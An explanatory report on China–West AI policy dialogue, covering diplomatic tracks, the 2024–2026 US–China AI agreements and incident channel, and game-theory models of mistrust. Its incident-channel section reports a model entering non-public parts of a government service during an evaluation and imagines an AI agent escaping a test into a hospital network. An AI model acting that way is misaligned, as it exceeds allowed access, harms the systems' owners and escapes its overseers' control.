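# Uncertainty, Trust and Reputational Risk in China–West AI Policy Work

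## What China–West AI policy work is and why it is hard to judge

China–West AI policy work is research, dialogue, advice and translation intended to improve understanding or agreement between Chinese and Western actors on the risks of artificial intelligence. Those risks include autonomous weapons hitting the wrong aircraft, AI tools helping terrorists design pathogens, and developers losing control of advanced systems. Serving diplomats do some of this work, and academics, retired officials, company researchers, analysts and translators do much of the rest. Both Washington and Beijing treat the subject as a matter of national security.

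The field is young. A dialogue between the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, and Tsinghua University in Beijing began in October 2019, according to Brookings (2025). American and Chinese officials held their first formal talks on AI only in May 2024, in Geneva. In September 2026 the two governments agreed to set up an incident channel, a direct line for warning each other of serious AI incidents.

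### Official and unofficial talks

Diplomats sort talks into tracks by who takes part. In track 1, officials speak for their governments, and only they can commit a state to anything. Track 1 talks on AI took place in September 2026, when Chinese and US teams discussed it during wider consultations on economic and trade issues, according to China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). Governments also use such talks to learn. *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) reported former officials' view that safety talks give Washington insight into Beijing's advances, risks and vulnerabilities, which is a good argument for the talks in Washington but presumably less welcome in Beijing.

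Track 1 talks go badly when nobody has prepared for them. Ryan Hass, a Brookings scholar who formerly worked on China in the US government, called the Biden administration's one attempt at an AI dialogue "shambolic". In Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026), he says the two sides arrived with different expectations of the agenda and of what they would achieve.

Track 2 dialogues take place without government officials. Guest, Aird and Heide (2023) note in *International AI safety dialogues* that participants may still have links to their governments, but everyone understands that they speak for themselves. In the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue, which is Track 2, the two teams have met in neutral countries with private funding and have deliberately kept the meetings quiet, according to Brookings' *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue*. By February 2024 they had met nine times. They had reached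 a common understanding that humans, not AI systems, must make the final decision to use nuclear weapons, and had begun a glossary that compares the two governments' published definitions of military AI terms.

Writing a glossary can help participants notice that they define terms differently. Jack Shanahan, a retired US general who joined track 2 talks around 2020, told DefenseScoop (*Experts link up in Thailand for US-China Track 2 dialogue on AI*, 2024) that the two sides had been talking past each other about lethal autonomous weapons. They saw how far their definitions differed only after both had written them down.

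Nothing people say in these meetings binds a government, partly by design. R. David Edelman, who takes part in the Brookings dialogue, says that governments keep "total deniability", so experts can try out an idea and drop it with little consequence. He also concedes that a track 2 group can never claim more access than track 1.

The ideas still have to reach officials, a step that scholars call transfer. A former senior US official told DefenseScoop that ex-officials talk to their old colleagues, "basically debrief over a beer", and hope the same happens on the Chinese side. *Track 2 Dialogues*, a 2023 evidence review by Fisher, Tadevosyan and Cuhadar for the United States Institute of Peace, cites Herman Kraft's "autonomy dilemma", in which participants close to officials gain influence and privileged information but their analysis becomes less critical. Guest and colleagues expect Chinese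 participants to have closer government connections, on average, than their US counterparts, so the two sides may be balancing influence and candour quite differently.

Track 1.5 dialogues bring together outside experts and officials acting in an unofficial capacity. Feng (2026), in *Third China-US Track 1.5 Dialogue held in Beijing*, described one for the Chinese state newspaper Global Times. About 40 people met on 25 August 2026 at the invitation of the Communist Party's International Department and the Asia Society, a US non-profit. Chinese officials attended, and Feng described the American participants as figures from strategic and business circles. Wang Yiwei, a professor at Renmin University, told the newspaper that the format lets people discuss sensitive issues and carry proposals to decision-makers. Officials can hear ideas first-hand, so those ideas can reach policymakers more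 directly. But the officials cannot make commitments, and their presence probably makes some participants more guarded. The Beijing meeting also covered trade, science and political trust, which left little time for technical detail on AI.

### Research, analysis, jobs and translation

Much of the work happens outside negotiations. The largest joint research project is the International AI Safety Report, a review of the science on what general-purpose AI can do and what could go wrong. The UK government led 28 countries and the European Union in launching it, as Pouget, Dennis and colleagues recount in *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks*. In *International AI Safety Report 2026*, Singer and Munga (2026) describe the second edition as the largest global collaboration on AI safety to date.

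Think-tank analysts explain one side to the other, or tell officials what to ask for. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) examines the origins and prospects of the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), a network of Chinese institutions. Shortly before the September 2026 talks, the Center for American Progress urged officials to find a way to define urgent safety concerns and to share AI research (*The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier*, 2026).

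Other people take safety jobs inside China. *China-related AI safety and governance*, a review by the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours, lists openings at companies such as DeepSeek and Alibaba, in university laboratories, and at think tanks. Most of those think tanks have some tie to the state, which gives their staff a more direct route to policymakers than many Western analysts have. The risk with the company jobs is that someone who joins to make the models safer may just help the company build them faster.

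Translation is perhaps the least controversial form of this work. Jeff Ding, who writes the ChinAI newsletter, notes that Chinese readers quickly get translations of Western coverage of AI, while English readers get far fewer translations of Chinese coverage. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* newsletter also helps fill this gap. In 2026 Concordia AI relayed a Chinese expert's conditions for talks with Washington, including reciprocity and a scope limited to high-risk issues, which a US official preparing an agenda would want to know.

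### Who takes part

- In the US government, the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy and the Treasury help to shape AI policy towards China, and members of Congress can open investigations.
- Chinese government bodies include the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a think tank within the industry ministry, and TC260, a committee of the national standards body; *Chinese AISI Counterparts* lists both as possible partners for Western AI safety institutes.
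- British officials helped to start the international report, and the UK runs one of the government AI safety institutes whose network first met in November 2024, as CSIS's *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024) describes.
- EU officials joined both efforts, and can influence developers elsewhere through regulation.
- AI companies hold much of the technical knowledge; an executive at OpenAI was "cautiously optimistic" about the US working with China, Capelouto (2026), in *OpenAI exec is 'cautiously optimistic' about the US working with China*, reported.
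- Think tanks and universities, Brookings and Tsinghua among them, host track 2 dialogues and publish analysis.
- Go-between groups bring the others together. Concordia AI, a Beijing-based social enterprise, works on track 2 dialogues and United Nations meetings, according to Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Kwan Yee Ng*, a staff profile. The Safe AI Forum hosts the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings between scientists.

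### The 80,000 Hours assessment

The career review starts from a public-goods problem. Everyone would benefit from safer AI, but whoever slows down to provide it bears the burden alone, so each actor does too little. Competition makes this worse, because a developer in a hurry may neglect safety. This is the case for people who can help China and the West coordinate. 80,000 Hours rates the path "sometimes recommended", meaning it could be the best option for some people with an unusually good fit, and calls its investigation "shallow".

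The review's best-known number is 80,000 Hours' guess that fewer than 100 people worked on China–West AI coordination in 2021. It assumes that fewer than 1,000 people worked full time on AI governance worldwide and that under a tenth of them worked on China–West coordination. The guess is based on an October 2021 count at the Centre for the Governance of AI and the Partnership on AI, where three of 60 staff (5 percent) worked on China-related topics. One more such hire would have raised that share by nearly two points, and because both organisations are Western, the count left out people at Chinese institutions. The review also includes material from 2025 and 2026, so readers could easily mistake the figure for a current one. It is decent evidence that the field was tiny in 2021, but weak evidence of its size now.

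80,000 Hours expects the median person on this path to have little impact, because four conditions must all hold. The person must be able to influence key decisions at the right moment. They must have the judgement and expertise to push those decisions in a good direction. Advanced AI must carry large enough risks or benefits for the decisions to matter. The coordination problem must be solvable, but not one that would have solved itself. As a hypothetical example, if each condition independently had a 50% chance of holding, all four would hold one time in sixteen. The recommendation is based on how much someone could achieve if all four hold, plus the usefulness of China expertise in other jobs.

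The reviewers also warn that people can do accidental damage, particularly by acting alone where one person's mistake harms everyone. For instance, someone might help bring about a sensible compromise that later enables a harmful use of AI. Time spent in China may also count against someone who later needs a security clearance, and the reviewers say they do not know how much it would hurt a career in Western governments and think tanks.

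### Four sources of difficulty

"Political uncertainty" covers several unknowns, one of which is what the other side intends. Americans and Chinese each see the other country as the problem, according to ABC News' *A global AI safety strategy depends on US-China cooperation* (2026). A Western researcher cannot directly check whether interest in safety testing from a Chinese colleague or his ministry is sincere, assigned, a way to pick up useful methods, or some mixture of these. The Chinese colleague has the same difficulty. Edelman's reply is that the Brookings dialogue relies on mutual interest rather than mutual trust. This is a less demanding standard, but someone still has to judge where the other side's interest ends.

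It can also be unclear what the law and the security services allow. A lawyer can answer some questions, such as whether a participant may share a piece of software, but nobody publishes the answers to the rest. The former official who spoke to DefenseScoop assumed that someone at every meeting had the job of collecting information on the Americans, but was relaxed about it because the Americans wanted to share information anyway. A participant's employer might be more concerned. IAPS's *Topics for Track IIs* identifies two kinds of leak to worry about: sharing know-how for building more dangerous systems, and unintentionally revealing what one's own side can already do.

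Third parties may misread a lawful meeting. Guest and colleagues warn that outsiders could see participants as improperly engaging with adversaries, and that officials could take the meeting for an unauthorised attempt at foreign policy. This could reduce the influence of the people in each country who care most about safety.

The last uncertainty is what governments will do next, as distinct from what they think today. Roytburg (2026), in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, reported that the two countries were discussing safety limits while President Trump publicly rejected them. The Atlantic Council's *Don't count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026), published ten days earlier, had a headline that ended with advice not to count the two leaders out either. That is close to useless as a forecast, but it was probably about as much as anyone could responsibly offer.

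A visit by Concordia AI shows how these problems accumulate. In October 2026 a delegation went to OpenAI's headquarters in San Francisco to brief staff on China's approach to AI safety. Maxwell (2026) reported the visit on 18 November in *Chinese AI Safety Group Visits Bay Area to Discuss Risks*, drawing on Politico. The same article also reported that the US and nine allies had signed an agreement on securing the AI supply chain against China, that the Treasury and the White House were discussing a rule requiring US companies to disclose their use of Chinese models, and that two Republican lawmakers had opened an investigation into such use. A hurried reader could easily connect these developments to the briefing, although none of them was about it.

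It matters which unknown a project faces, because settling one does little to settle the others. A software transfer can be illegal even if the counterpart is honest, and a project approved by a lawyer can still attract hostile headlines. More research does not always help either. Someone can look up the law, but whoever will make next spring's decision in Washington or Beijing may not have decided yet.

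### Why feedback is poor

People usually get better at judging risky work by seeing how earlier attempts turned out, but in China–West AI policy work they mostly cannot see this. The Brookings and Tsinghua teams worked discreetly so that their governments could gain confidence in dealing with each other directly, and Guest and colleagues recommend that organisers never reveal who said what. These rules are sensible for a good conversation, but they leave outsiders no way to trace an idea from a dialogue when it turns up in a government's position.

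The public evidence that these dialogues influence policy is testimony, often from participants. One member of the Thailand dialogue told DefenseScoop that AI "probably wouldn't have been" among the results of the 2023 meeting between Presidents Biden and Xi without track 2. In *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks* (2024), Ya-Qin Zhang, a Tsinghua professor and former president of the Chinese technology company Baidu, credits the International Dialogues on AI Safety with statements that many governments, including China's, have used in making policy. The ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency, similarly claims in *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) that track 2 statements informed later official negotiations. These claims could all be true, but nobody can observe what would have happened without the dialogues.

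A visible success can be weak evidence that the dialogues work, as some made-up numbers illustrate. Suppose AI had a 60 percent chance of reaching the presidents' agenda without the dialogues' help and a 70 percent chance with it. An observer who starts at even odds on whether the dialogues work, and then sees AI on the agenda, should move only to about 54 percent (0.7 / (0.7 + 0.6)). The observer's estimate would barely change, even though ten percentage points is a large effect for a few dozen people to have on a summit.

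Formal research is of limited help in judging this work. Fisher and colleagues found that the evidence on whether dialogue changes policy comes mostly from single case studies, and that few researchers have run randomised experiments on how it changes participants. Their review also concentrates on entrenched conflicts between identity groups, which are very different from model testing. Hass says that progress in his dialogue has been "very jagged", with meetings that seemed to achieve nothing and then sudden steps forward, so a year without results doesn't show whether a project is slow or has failed. Some of the benefit may also be capacity that goes unused for years. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) treats diplomacy partly as infrastructure for negotiating more substantial commitments later.

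Failures are just as hard to see. An official who quietly stops returning a researcher's calls does not announce it.

### A workshop on testing AI models

In an invented example, a US think tank and a Chinese university want to hold a two-day workshop on methods for testing AI models, such as how to find out before release whether a model would help someone carry out a cyberattack. No officials would take part, which makes this track 2, and nobody plans to sign anything.

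The organisers have to choose a venue. Guest and colleagues suggest Singapore or Switzerland, which have fairly good relations with both countries, but it is unclear whether a neutral venue would calm critics or look like concealment. The source of funding also matters. The Pugwash Conferences, which brought together scientists from both sides of the Cold War to discuss nuclear arms control, seem to have lost credibility in the US because much of their funding came from Cyrus Eaton, whom critics saw as biased towards communism. The organisers must also decide whether to publish the list of participants. Secrecy might protect a junior researcher from attack, but it would also deny her credit for taking part.

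The organisers then face harder questions. Can the Americans tell whether their guests want to make models safer, learn how US laboratories test them, or both, and should that change the agenda? How much can anyone say about a test without showing others how to build a more dangerous model? Which participants need permission, and from whom? Should each side tell its own government beforehand, when officials might help, object, or ask for a report afterwards? Should the meeting go ahead if Washington announces new restrictions the week before? If the two days go well but nothing visible happens for a year, how would the organisers know whether to hold a second meeting?

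## What US–China talks on AI have produced since 2024

Since 2024, American and Chinese officials have put very little about AI in writing: a statement on nuclear weapons, an agreement to hold a regular dialogue, and a plan for an incident channel. In spoken remarks in November 2026, a US official also described an understanding on military decisions. The two governments often publish separate accounts of the same meeting, so finding out what they agreed requires comparing the accounts.

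### Geneva and Lima, 2024

Presidents Biden and Xi agreed at Woodside, California, in November 2023 that their governments' experts should discuss the risks of advanced AI. Delegations met in Geneva on 14 May 2024. According to the White House's *Statement from NSC Spokesperson Adrienne Watson* (2024), the American delegation came from the White House, the State Department and the Commerce Department. The Chinese delegation came from five government bodies, including the foreign and science ministries and the internet regulator, and from the Communist Party's foreign affairs office. The White House called the discussion "candid and constructive", and "candid" in a diplomatic statement usually means people disagreed. China-US Focus (2024) reported that the meeting produced no decisions, deliverables or joint statement, although both governments said they were satisfied.

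*Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026), an American account of the meeting, is less polite. It reports that the Chinese delegates treated US worries about runaway AI as academic and quickly turned to export controls. In it, Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, says Beijing naturally sees any American proposal to limit a capability "as being a trap".

Six months later, at a summit in Lima, Biden and Xi agreed for the first time that humans, not AI, would make any decision to use nuclear weapons. GZERO Media's *China says no to AI-powered nukes* noted that China had reportedly spent months resisting nuclear arms talks. *Fears of an AI breakthrough* describes the promise much more broadly, as keeping AI out of nuclear command and control. Under the narrower version, a government could leave the launch decision to a human and still use AI to sift satellite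 warnings or draft a commander's options. The narrower version is the safer reading, and the agreement included no public method for either side to verify even that.

It is hard to say how much the Geneva talks contributed to the Lima statement, because the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue had reached the same understanding before the officials first met. Sullivan calls the statement "a breaking of the seal". Sandia National Laboratories' *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025) calls the results of the official talks "modest".

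### The gap, and the 2026 talks

Sullivan says he told the incoming Trump team to continue the dialogue. The next formal talks on AI came 28 months after the Geneva talks. Malay Mail (2026) reported in May 2026 that little further cooperation had followed the nuclear statement, and that the White House had recently accused Chinese entities of "industrial-scale" efforts to steal US technology.

Better models probably helped end the gap in talks. Shortly before Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May 2026, Carnegie Endowment (2026) pointed out that leading US models had found security flaws that experts had missed for decades, and that Chinese models would likely soon be able to do the same. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had warned that criminals or others could use AI to attack American banks at scale. That may be partly why a finance minister has done most of the public talking about AI safety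 with China.

The leaders met on 14 May 2026, two years after the Geneva talks. China was first to announce a result, when foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said the presidents had agreed to launch a government-to-government dialogue on AI. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* reported that the White House had not formally announced the dialogue, although Trump and Bessent had more or less confirmed it in interviews.

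On 7 September, when a reporter asked whether the dialogue would take place, China said only that the two sides were in contact about AI (Li, 2026, *中美将举行人工智能对话？*). The dialogue took place 13 days later, as part of a round of trade consultations. Economic officials from both countries discussed a communication channel for AI concerns, according to Euronews' *US and China to seek 'AI dialogue' to communicate shared concerns* (2026). China Daily described the exchanges as "candid, in-depth and constructive", the same wording used for the Geneva talks with one adjective added. Attaching AI to the trade talks gave it negotiators who had their leaders' attention, but it also tied AI to a timetable that depended largely on tariffs.

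### The September 2026 texts

Xi made a state visit to Washington from 23 to 25 September. Before the visit, Trump had dismissed fears that AI might threaten humanity as a "sick conspiracy" to help China, and Chinese state-backed media had called American warnings fearmongering, according to ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). Both men were warmer at the White House. Xi said the two countries should each play to their strengths rather than guard against each other, and Trump said that AI concerned the future of humanity and that they should keep talking, according to the Russian state agency Sputnik's *中美两国元首同意将相关新兴技术称为“超级智能”，而非“人工智能”* (2026).

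Late on 25 September, Washington time, the US government posted the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026). Xinhua published China's list, *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), the next day. AI is the seventh of its eight items. ChinaTechNews quotes both governments' AI passages, which are each three sentences long and nearly identical.

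| | US text | Chinese text |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" |
| Status | The two countries "established" it | The two sides "agree on the establishment" of it |
| Purpose | To "exchange views on risks and benefits related to SI" | The same words, with "AI" for "SI" |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
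| Incident channel | They "agreed to establish" a channel "for SI incidents" | They "agree to establish" a channel "for AI incidents" |

Sentences this similar almost certainly came from a shared draft, which means both governments accepted a dialogue and a channel in the same terms and neither was overstating a vague conversation. Both also use the phrase "next exchange", so they seem to count the trade-round talks of 20 September as the first.

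The White House said that both leaders had agreed to use the term "super intelligence", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). But a Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson said that Beijing attached importance to the US position and "respects their choice of the term", according to Xinhua's *China respects U.S. choice on what term to use for artificial intelligence* (2026). This wording respects the US choice without adopting the term. Either the White House overstated the agreement, or Xi agreed only that Americans could use the term they preferred.

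The different names don't show that the two governments have different technologies in mind. Trump proposed "SI" because he disliked the term "AI", and both texts refer to the technology's "risks and benefits". The difference could still cause trouble later, because outside the administration "superintelligence" usually means a system far more capable than people. An official who wanted to keep an ordinary model's embarrassing failure quiet could argue that it was not an SI incident. There is no public sign that anyone has tried this.

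The dates differ by a preposition, and an October session would have satisfied "by November" but not "in November". Sputnik's Chinese version of the US text says the meeting would take place *before* November, so its readers might have thought the Americans had promised an October session. By 10 November Bessent was describing the dialogue as still to come, so the difference no longer mattered. The difference between "established" and "agree on the establishment" is probably more informative, since the White House presented the dialogue as already set up, while China presented it as a decision to start. But officials wrote these English texts in a hurry, and a single verb is weak evidence.

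Another Chinese account goes further than either text, describing a much larger commitment than exchanging views on risks. According to Guangming Online's *Xi's state visit leads to new progress in constructive China-U.S. relationship* (2026), Foreign Minister Wang Yi said the leaders had agreed to make good use of AI dialogue mechanisms and to "jointly prevent the misuse and abuse of AI".

### How the incident channel would work

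Bessent has said that either government should be able to notify the other quickly of a serious incident involving its own models. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found that public statements do not cover who would staff the notification channel, which incidents should be reported, or what should happen after an alert. It is therefore unclear how the channel would work if, for example, an American company's AI agent escaped a test and entered a Chinese hospital's network.

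1. **Detection.** Somebody has to notice, and it will often be the company. This is not far-fetched. OpenAI has said that in June 2026, during an internal training and evaluation exercise, one of its models entered non-public parts of an Australian government service for health statistics. A government cannot pass on what a company has not told it, and the September texts contain nothing about companies.
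2. **Decision to notify.** An official then decides whether the incident is serious enough. The governments have published no threshold. Bessent's wording covers a country's own models, but it is unclear whose model it is when a Chinese company publishes one for anyone to download and a criminal in a third country runs it.
3. **Message.** The sender needs to know how quickly to write and how much to include. "Swiftly" is not a number of hours. The hospital would want to know how the agent got in, which is also what an attacker would want to know. Kyle Chan, a Brookings fellow, suggests starting with limited technical information that reveals nothing sensitive.
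4. **Receipt.** Somebody in Beijing has to be awake, confirm that the message is genuine, understand it and know whom to call. Neither government has said which office this would be.
5. **Response.** The recipient might acknowledge the message, ask for help, disconnect systems or retaliate. Christopher LaRoche, writing in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, argues that the two countries have no common understanding of how to respond, so one side could mistake a technical accident for an attack.

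Some people in China have noticed the same gaps. Yuyuan Tantian, a commentary account linked to the state broadcaster, talked to people involved in the negotiations for its early October article *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*. The article argued that the two sides first need to settle what counts as a major risk and which model behaviour counts as a serious loss of control. They should then agree which incidents to report, how quickly, with what information, and what happens to a government that fails to report. The last point is ambitious because it would come closer to obliging governments to report than a telephone line does.

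An agreed threshold for sending alerts makes the absence of an alert more informative. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that analysts in Beijing think the intrusion at the hospital is equally likely to be an accident or an attack. They believe Washington would send an alert after 80 percent of accidents, and after 10 percent of attacks as a cover story. An alert would then raise their estimate of the chance of an accident from 50 to 89 percent (0.8 / (0.8 + 0.1)), and no alert would lower it to 18 percent (0.2 / (0.2 + 0.9)). Now suppose that nobody has agreed a threshold, so Washington would report only 30 percent of accidents, but still send an alert after 10 percent of attacks. An alert would then raise the estimate to 75 percent, and no alert would lower it only to 44 percent.

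A vague channel is weak, but even a good one carries a risk. Once Beijing expects alerts, a missed one looks like guilt, even if a duty officer in Washington just thought the incident was too small to mention. This is a reason to set low reporting thresholds and send regular test messages, neither of which requires much trust.

According to China's September list, the two militaries will also conclude a memorandum on crisis communication "as soon as possible". *China and the US agree* (Wu, 2026) called the one-page Chinese statement light on details. If an AI incident looked like an attack, officials could plausibly use the civilian channel, the military one or both, and conflicting messages might be worse than a late one.

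### Shenzhen and military decisions

On 10 November Bessent said in New York that he expected the two sides to use the dialogue to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment "firmly in command", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He said the leaders' meeting in Shenzhen would advance this work.

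Trump and Xi met on 19 November, three days after the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips. The next day, Bessent told CNBC that the presidents had agreed "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes". He counted this among the trip's main achievements (Reuters, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, AsiaOne, 2026).

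He began with "any military decisions", then said that SI should not be autonomous for "major military actions", and later that no "major military operation" should start without a human. Those are very different promises. A drone that picks its own target in a skirmish would break the first but perhaps not the other two. "Involved" is also weak, since a person who approves a list of targets in a few seconds is involved. The Lima statement was narrower, but it was clearer that the human's role is to decide.

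China's published account confirms none of this. In the official readout, *习近平会见美国总统特朗普* (Yang and Wang, 2026), Xi says the two countries should communicate and coordinate more, guard against AI safety risks and ensure that AI always remains under human control. The readout does not mention either Xi or Trump discussing military decisions. The two sides agreed to draw up an "action plan" for the relationship in general. The September compromise on names seems to have held, because in the readout Trump uses the Chinese term for "super intelligence" while Xi says "artificial intelligence".

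Xi's sentence is compatible with what Bessent described, and a readout is not a transcript, so leaving the understanding out of the Chinese readout does not amount to a denial. The omission is still informative, because a sentence there would have been an easy way for Beijing to start presenting the understanding to its military or the public as a commitment. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that more than a week later neither side had explained how the understanding would work. For now, it is best treated as one government's description of a conversation, and a briefing should attribute it to Bessent rather than to both countries.

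### Did the November session take place?

It is unclear whether the US–China AI dialogue has met. On 8 October a Bloomberg reporter asked China's foreign ministry when the first meeting would be and whether senior officials would attend. The spokeswoman, Mao Ning, referred the reporter to "the responsible department" without naming it, according to Wallstreetcn's *中美人工智能对话机制首次会议将何时举行？*. On 17 November EconoTimes noted that the governments had still not announced a date. Neither the Chinese readout of the Shenzhen meeting nor Reuters' report of Bessent's interview mentions a session.

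In the last week of November, outside observers were still focused on what would come next. Brookings' announcement for a 23 November event, *What is next for the US-China AI safety dialogue?* (2026), advertised a discussion of how the two countries were moving forward with the dialogue and the channel. Gilad Abiri's opinion article in Caixin, *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), appeared a day later with a caption that still described the next session as due in November. Abiri proposed that the two countries next discuss what developers must do before they release a system.

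Officials may have met quietly, or in the last days of the month. Either government could also count what their teams discussed in Shenzhen as the "exchange". But if both sides had wanted to publicize a session, there would probably have been more public evidence of it by then.

### How well did people predict these steps?

Nobody seems to have published probabilities for these events, so we can't score the forecasts properly, though we can still compare what people expected with what happened.

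Predictions that the talks would produce little have tended to be accurate. SecurityWeek's *China and US Envoys Will Hold First Top-Level Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence*, published just before the Geneva meeting, said the meeting was billed as an opening exchange of views, which it was. Before the Shenzhen trip, Trump administration officials said there would be no announcement on the tariff cuts under discussion, and Bessent offered no specifics afterwards. Both predictions came from people close to the negotiations, and forecasts that little will happen are the easiest to get right.

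The timing of meetings has been much harder to predict. Leaders announced talks in November 2023, and officials met six months later. Leaders announced talks again in May 2026, and officials met four months later. A planner could reasonably have guessed that the next meeting would also take four to six months. The September texts put it about two months away, in November. Two delays are weak evidence, but they would have been a reason to doubt that date.

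Rhetoric has been a poor guide to whether the two governments would agree on AI. Someone who took Trump's "sick conspiracy" remark and the Chinese accusations of fearmongering at face value in early September would have expected no agreement that month. Even specialists following the summit had trouble describing its outcome. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) reported on the evening of 25 September that the leaders had finished "without a formal AI agreement", although US officials had announced plans for an incident line beforehand. The White House posted its fact sheet less than six hours later. The paper's wording is arguably still correct, because two press releases are not a formal agreement. But an accurate summary can go out of date within hours, and a forecast depends heavily on what the forecaster counts as an agreement.

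People have also struggled to predict the subject of the talks. Yuyuan Tantian expected the November talks to cover risk grades and reporting rules, and Bessent expected pre-release testing. Bessent's eventual announcement concerned military decisions, which he had hinted at only vaguely in an earlier remark about human judgment.

Domino Theory's *How Chip Export Controls Might Factor Into the U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue* quotes Paul Triolo, a partner at the consultancy DGA Group, who argues that publicly portraying Chinese AI as the product of theft and loopholes will make technical safety dialogue "harder, not easier". The article reports similar worries about tighter export controls. It is still unclear whether Triolo is right. The leaders met on schedule three days after the new chip restrictions, so the controls did not stop top-level talks. If the technical session did not take place,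 that would fit his forecast, but it would also fit ordinary delay.

For the organisers of the hypothetical workshop on testing AI models, this record is more useful for planning than for forecasting. If they had scheduled their two days for late October to send a paper on testing methods to the November session, they would have picked a subject that Bessent said he wanted to discuss. But they would have had no confirmed date and no named Chinese office to send the paper to. A paper that is still worth reading six months later would be a better choice than one written for a particular meeting.

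Trump and Xi expect to meet for the fourth time in 2026 at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. Reuters expects them to address the unfinished tariff cuts and the trade truce, which they extended by only two months in September. Bessent says he is approaching the meeting with "a very realistic point of view". If AI comes up, a Chinese statement about military decisions or a published definition of a serious incident would be more useful than another promise to keep talking.

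## Why mistrust persists even when both sides want safety

Two governments can both want careful testing of AI models and still not get it, because each would lose out by being careful alone. Political scientists studied this problem long before AI, mostly to explain arms races. Their models are crude, but they help distinguish changes that would make cooperation more likely from those that only sound good.

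### The assurance game

The political scientist Robert Jervis borrows a story from Rousseau in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978). If all the hunters stay at their posts, they trap a stag and eat well. If one leaves to chase a rabbit, he eats a little and the others go hungry. None of them prefers rabbit, but a hunter leaves because he suspects that another is about to.

Game theorists call this situation an assurance game. Both players do best when both cooperate, but doubt alone can stop them. In the better-known prisoner's dilemma, doubt is only part of the problem, because each player does best by exploiting a partner who cooperates.

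For AI, cooperating might mean requiring a country's developers to finish an agreed set of safety tests before releasing a model. A government that waives the tests while its rival requires them gets its models out first. The invented payoffs below show how one government might value the four possible outcomes.

| | The other side cooperates | The other side does not |
|---|---|---|
| This side cooperates | R = 4 | S = −3 |
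| This side does not | T = 3 | P = 1 |

Let p be the chance that the other side cooperates. On average, cooperating is worth pR + (1 − p)S, and not cooperating is worth pT + (1 − p)P. Cooperating pays when the first is at least as large as the second, which rearranges to:

p ≥ (P − S) / ((R − T) + (P − S))

P − S is how much worse it is to be careful alone than for neither side to be careful. R − T is how much better it is to join a careful partner than to exploit one. With these payoffs the threshold is 4 / (1 + 4), or 0.8. A government that thinks its rival is 60 percent likely to cooperate would expect 1.2 from cooperating and 2.2 from not cooperating, so it would refuse, even though joint cooperation is the outcome it likes best. If the rival reasons the same way, both refuse, and each can treat the other's refusal as confirmation of its doubts.

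Verification helps by reducing the loss from being cheated. If inspectors could catch cheating early enough to raise S from −3 to 0, the threshold would fall to 1 / (1 + 1), or 0.5. The same government would then cooperate, even though it is still only 60 percent confident.

Beliefs about AI itself also change the threshold. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) argues that if people lose control of a superintelligent system, everyone could lose the race, including whoever built it. An official who accepts this should set P much lower. If P fell from 1 to −2, the threshold would fall from 0.8 to 0.5, even without inspectors.

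But they also quote a warning from Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang that officials might accept a double-digit risk of losing control if the alternative was falling behind a rival. For such an official, S is far lower than −3. If S were −10 and P were −2, the threshold would be 0.89. So some of the disagreement in Washington over whether to work with Beijing is probably about how bad these two outcomes would be, rather than about China.

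### The security dilemma

Mistrust can also grow without either side wanting it to. In a security dilemma, the steps one state takes to protect itself make other states less safe. Those states respond, and the first state sees their response as a threat. *The Security Dilemma Revisited*, a later examination of Jervis's argument, describes how this "spiral model" can lead states with compatible goals into competition and even war.

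In Jervis's account, the severity of the security dilemma depends on whether attack is easier than defence and whether outsiders can tell defensive preparations from offensive ones. If defence is easier and looks different from attack, a state can protect itself without alarming its neighbours.

AI does badly on the second condition. *The GPT Dilemma* (Hickey, 2024) points out that general-purpose models make it cheap to turn civilian systems to military use, so it is hard to tell why another state is building them. Rendall and colleagues add that officials cannot count AI capabilities as easily as planes and missiles, and that assessments of those capabilities are often wrong. Experts disagree about the first condition, whether AI favours attackers or defenders. Some fear that it will favour attackers, for example by helping them to invent biological weapons. The political scientist James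 Fearon expects countermeasures to protect a nuclear deterrent even from a superintelligent system.

The organisers of the workshop on testing AI models face a small version of the same dilemma. Testing whether a model could help with a cyberattack is defensive work, but a team that becomes good at it also learns which models would be useful for carrying one out.

Public statements can also feed a spiral of mistrust. When China's defence minister, Wei Fenghe, said his country would "fight to the very end" if Taiwan seceded, Americans took this as an escalation. The Chinese side maintains he was only restating existing policy.

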